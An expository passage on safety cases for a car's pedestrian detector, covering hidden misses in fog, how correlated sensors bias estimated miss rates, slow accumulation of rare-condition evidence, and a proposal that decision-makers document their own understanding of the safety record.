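The simulator gave the cone monitor the position of every cone. A car on the road has no such record of what is around it, so if it misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, its log may show nothing unusual. The fog share is a good trigger partly because people can check the weather in a recording without knowing whether the detector missed anyone.

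A second sensor can reveal some misses, but only if it does not fail in the same situations. Suppose a car meets 1,000 pedestrians in fog and its camera misses 150. Its radar finds 85% of those the camera detects but only half of those the camera misses. Among the 797 people the radar finds, the camera missed 75, so the team would estimate a miss rate of 9.4% instead of 15%. People can review a random sample of recordings to look for the rest, although they also have trouble seeing pedestrians in fog.

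Evidence about rare situations accumulates slowly after release. If fog makes up 0.1% of encounters, a fleet with 10,000 encounters a month meets ten pedestrians in fog, and repeating the test on 400 would take more than three years. This hardly matters for the overall claim, because even if the detector missed everyone in fog, it would miss about 12,000 people per million overall, which is still within the limit. But if the safety case contains a separate claim about fog, that claim will depend on staged tests for years. Evidence from before a software update may not count unless the team can show that the update left the detector's behaviour in fog unchanged.

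The National Academies note a similar problem for software that detects unfamiliar objects. Anyone relying on its measured error rate assumes that the unfamiliar objects in the test resemble those it will encounter in operation, which nobody can check before release. The Academies want developers to collect new cases from operation, retrain on them and verify the system again. Each round changes the dataset, so the team should also revisit its record of why it chose that dataset.

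### Whether the decision-maker understands the record

A manager may sign the entry for B without being able to explain it. In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposed adding two documents to a safety case to make this visible. The first explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision, including which simplifications are close enough to the truth. In the second, the decision-maker states what they personally understand and where they rely on somebody else.

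The decision-maker should be able to reason through the argument, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it, and say how new evidence would require revising it. For dataset B, an assessor could ask what happens if fog makes up 3% of encounters. A decision-maker who understands the record would answer that B would then miss about 15,200 people per million and exceed the limit. The assessor could also test whether the decision-maker can challenge the argument by asking which conditions the comparison left out and checking whether the answer includes snow.

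The decision-maker also records what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. For example, a manager needs to know that the 1.8% limit comes from only 400 fog scenes, but does not need to know how the software calculates a Beta distribution, provided that someone competent has checked it.

In the study's trial, a team of four worked for 12 weeks on a fictional robotics company. They found that writing the personal statements exposed gaps in their own understanding, even though they had worked on the safety case. They devised tests of understanding but did not take them, so the trial does not show that passing such a test leads to better decisions.

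The study also warns that a polished safety case can look convincing because its authors have left out awkward facts or drawn the system boundary too narrowly. Precise figures can make such a case look even more convincing. B's largest regret, calculated in the previous section as 1,784 misses per million, depends on two assumed fog shares. If the higher share is 3% instead of 2%, the regret rises to about 2,280. The entry for B therefore rounds its regrets and gives the range of fog shares next to them.
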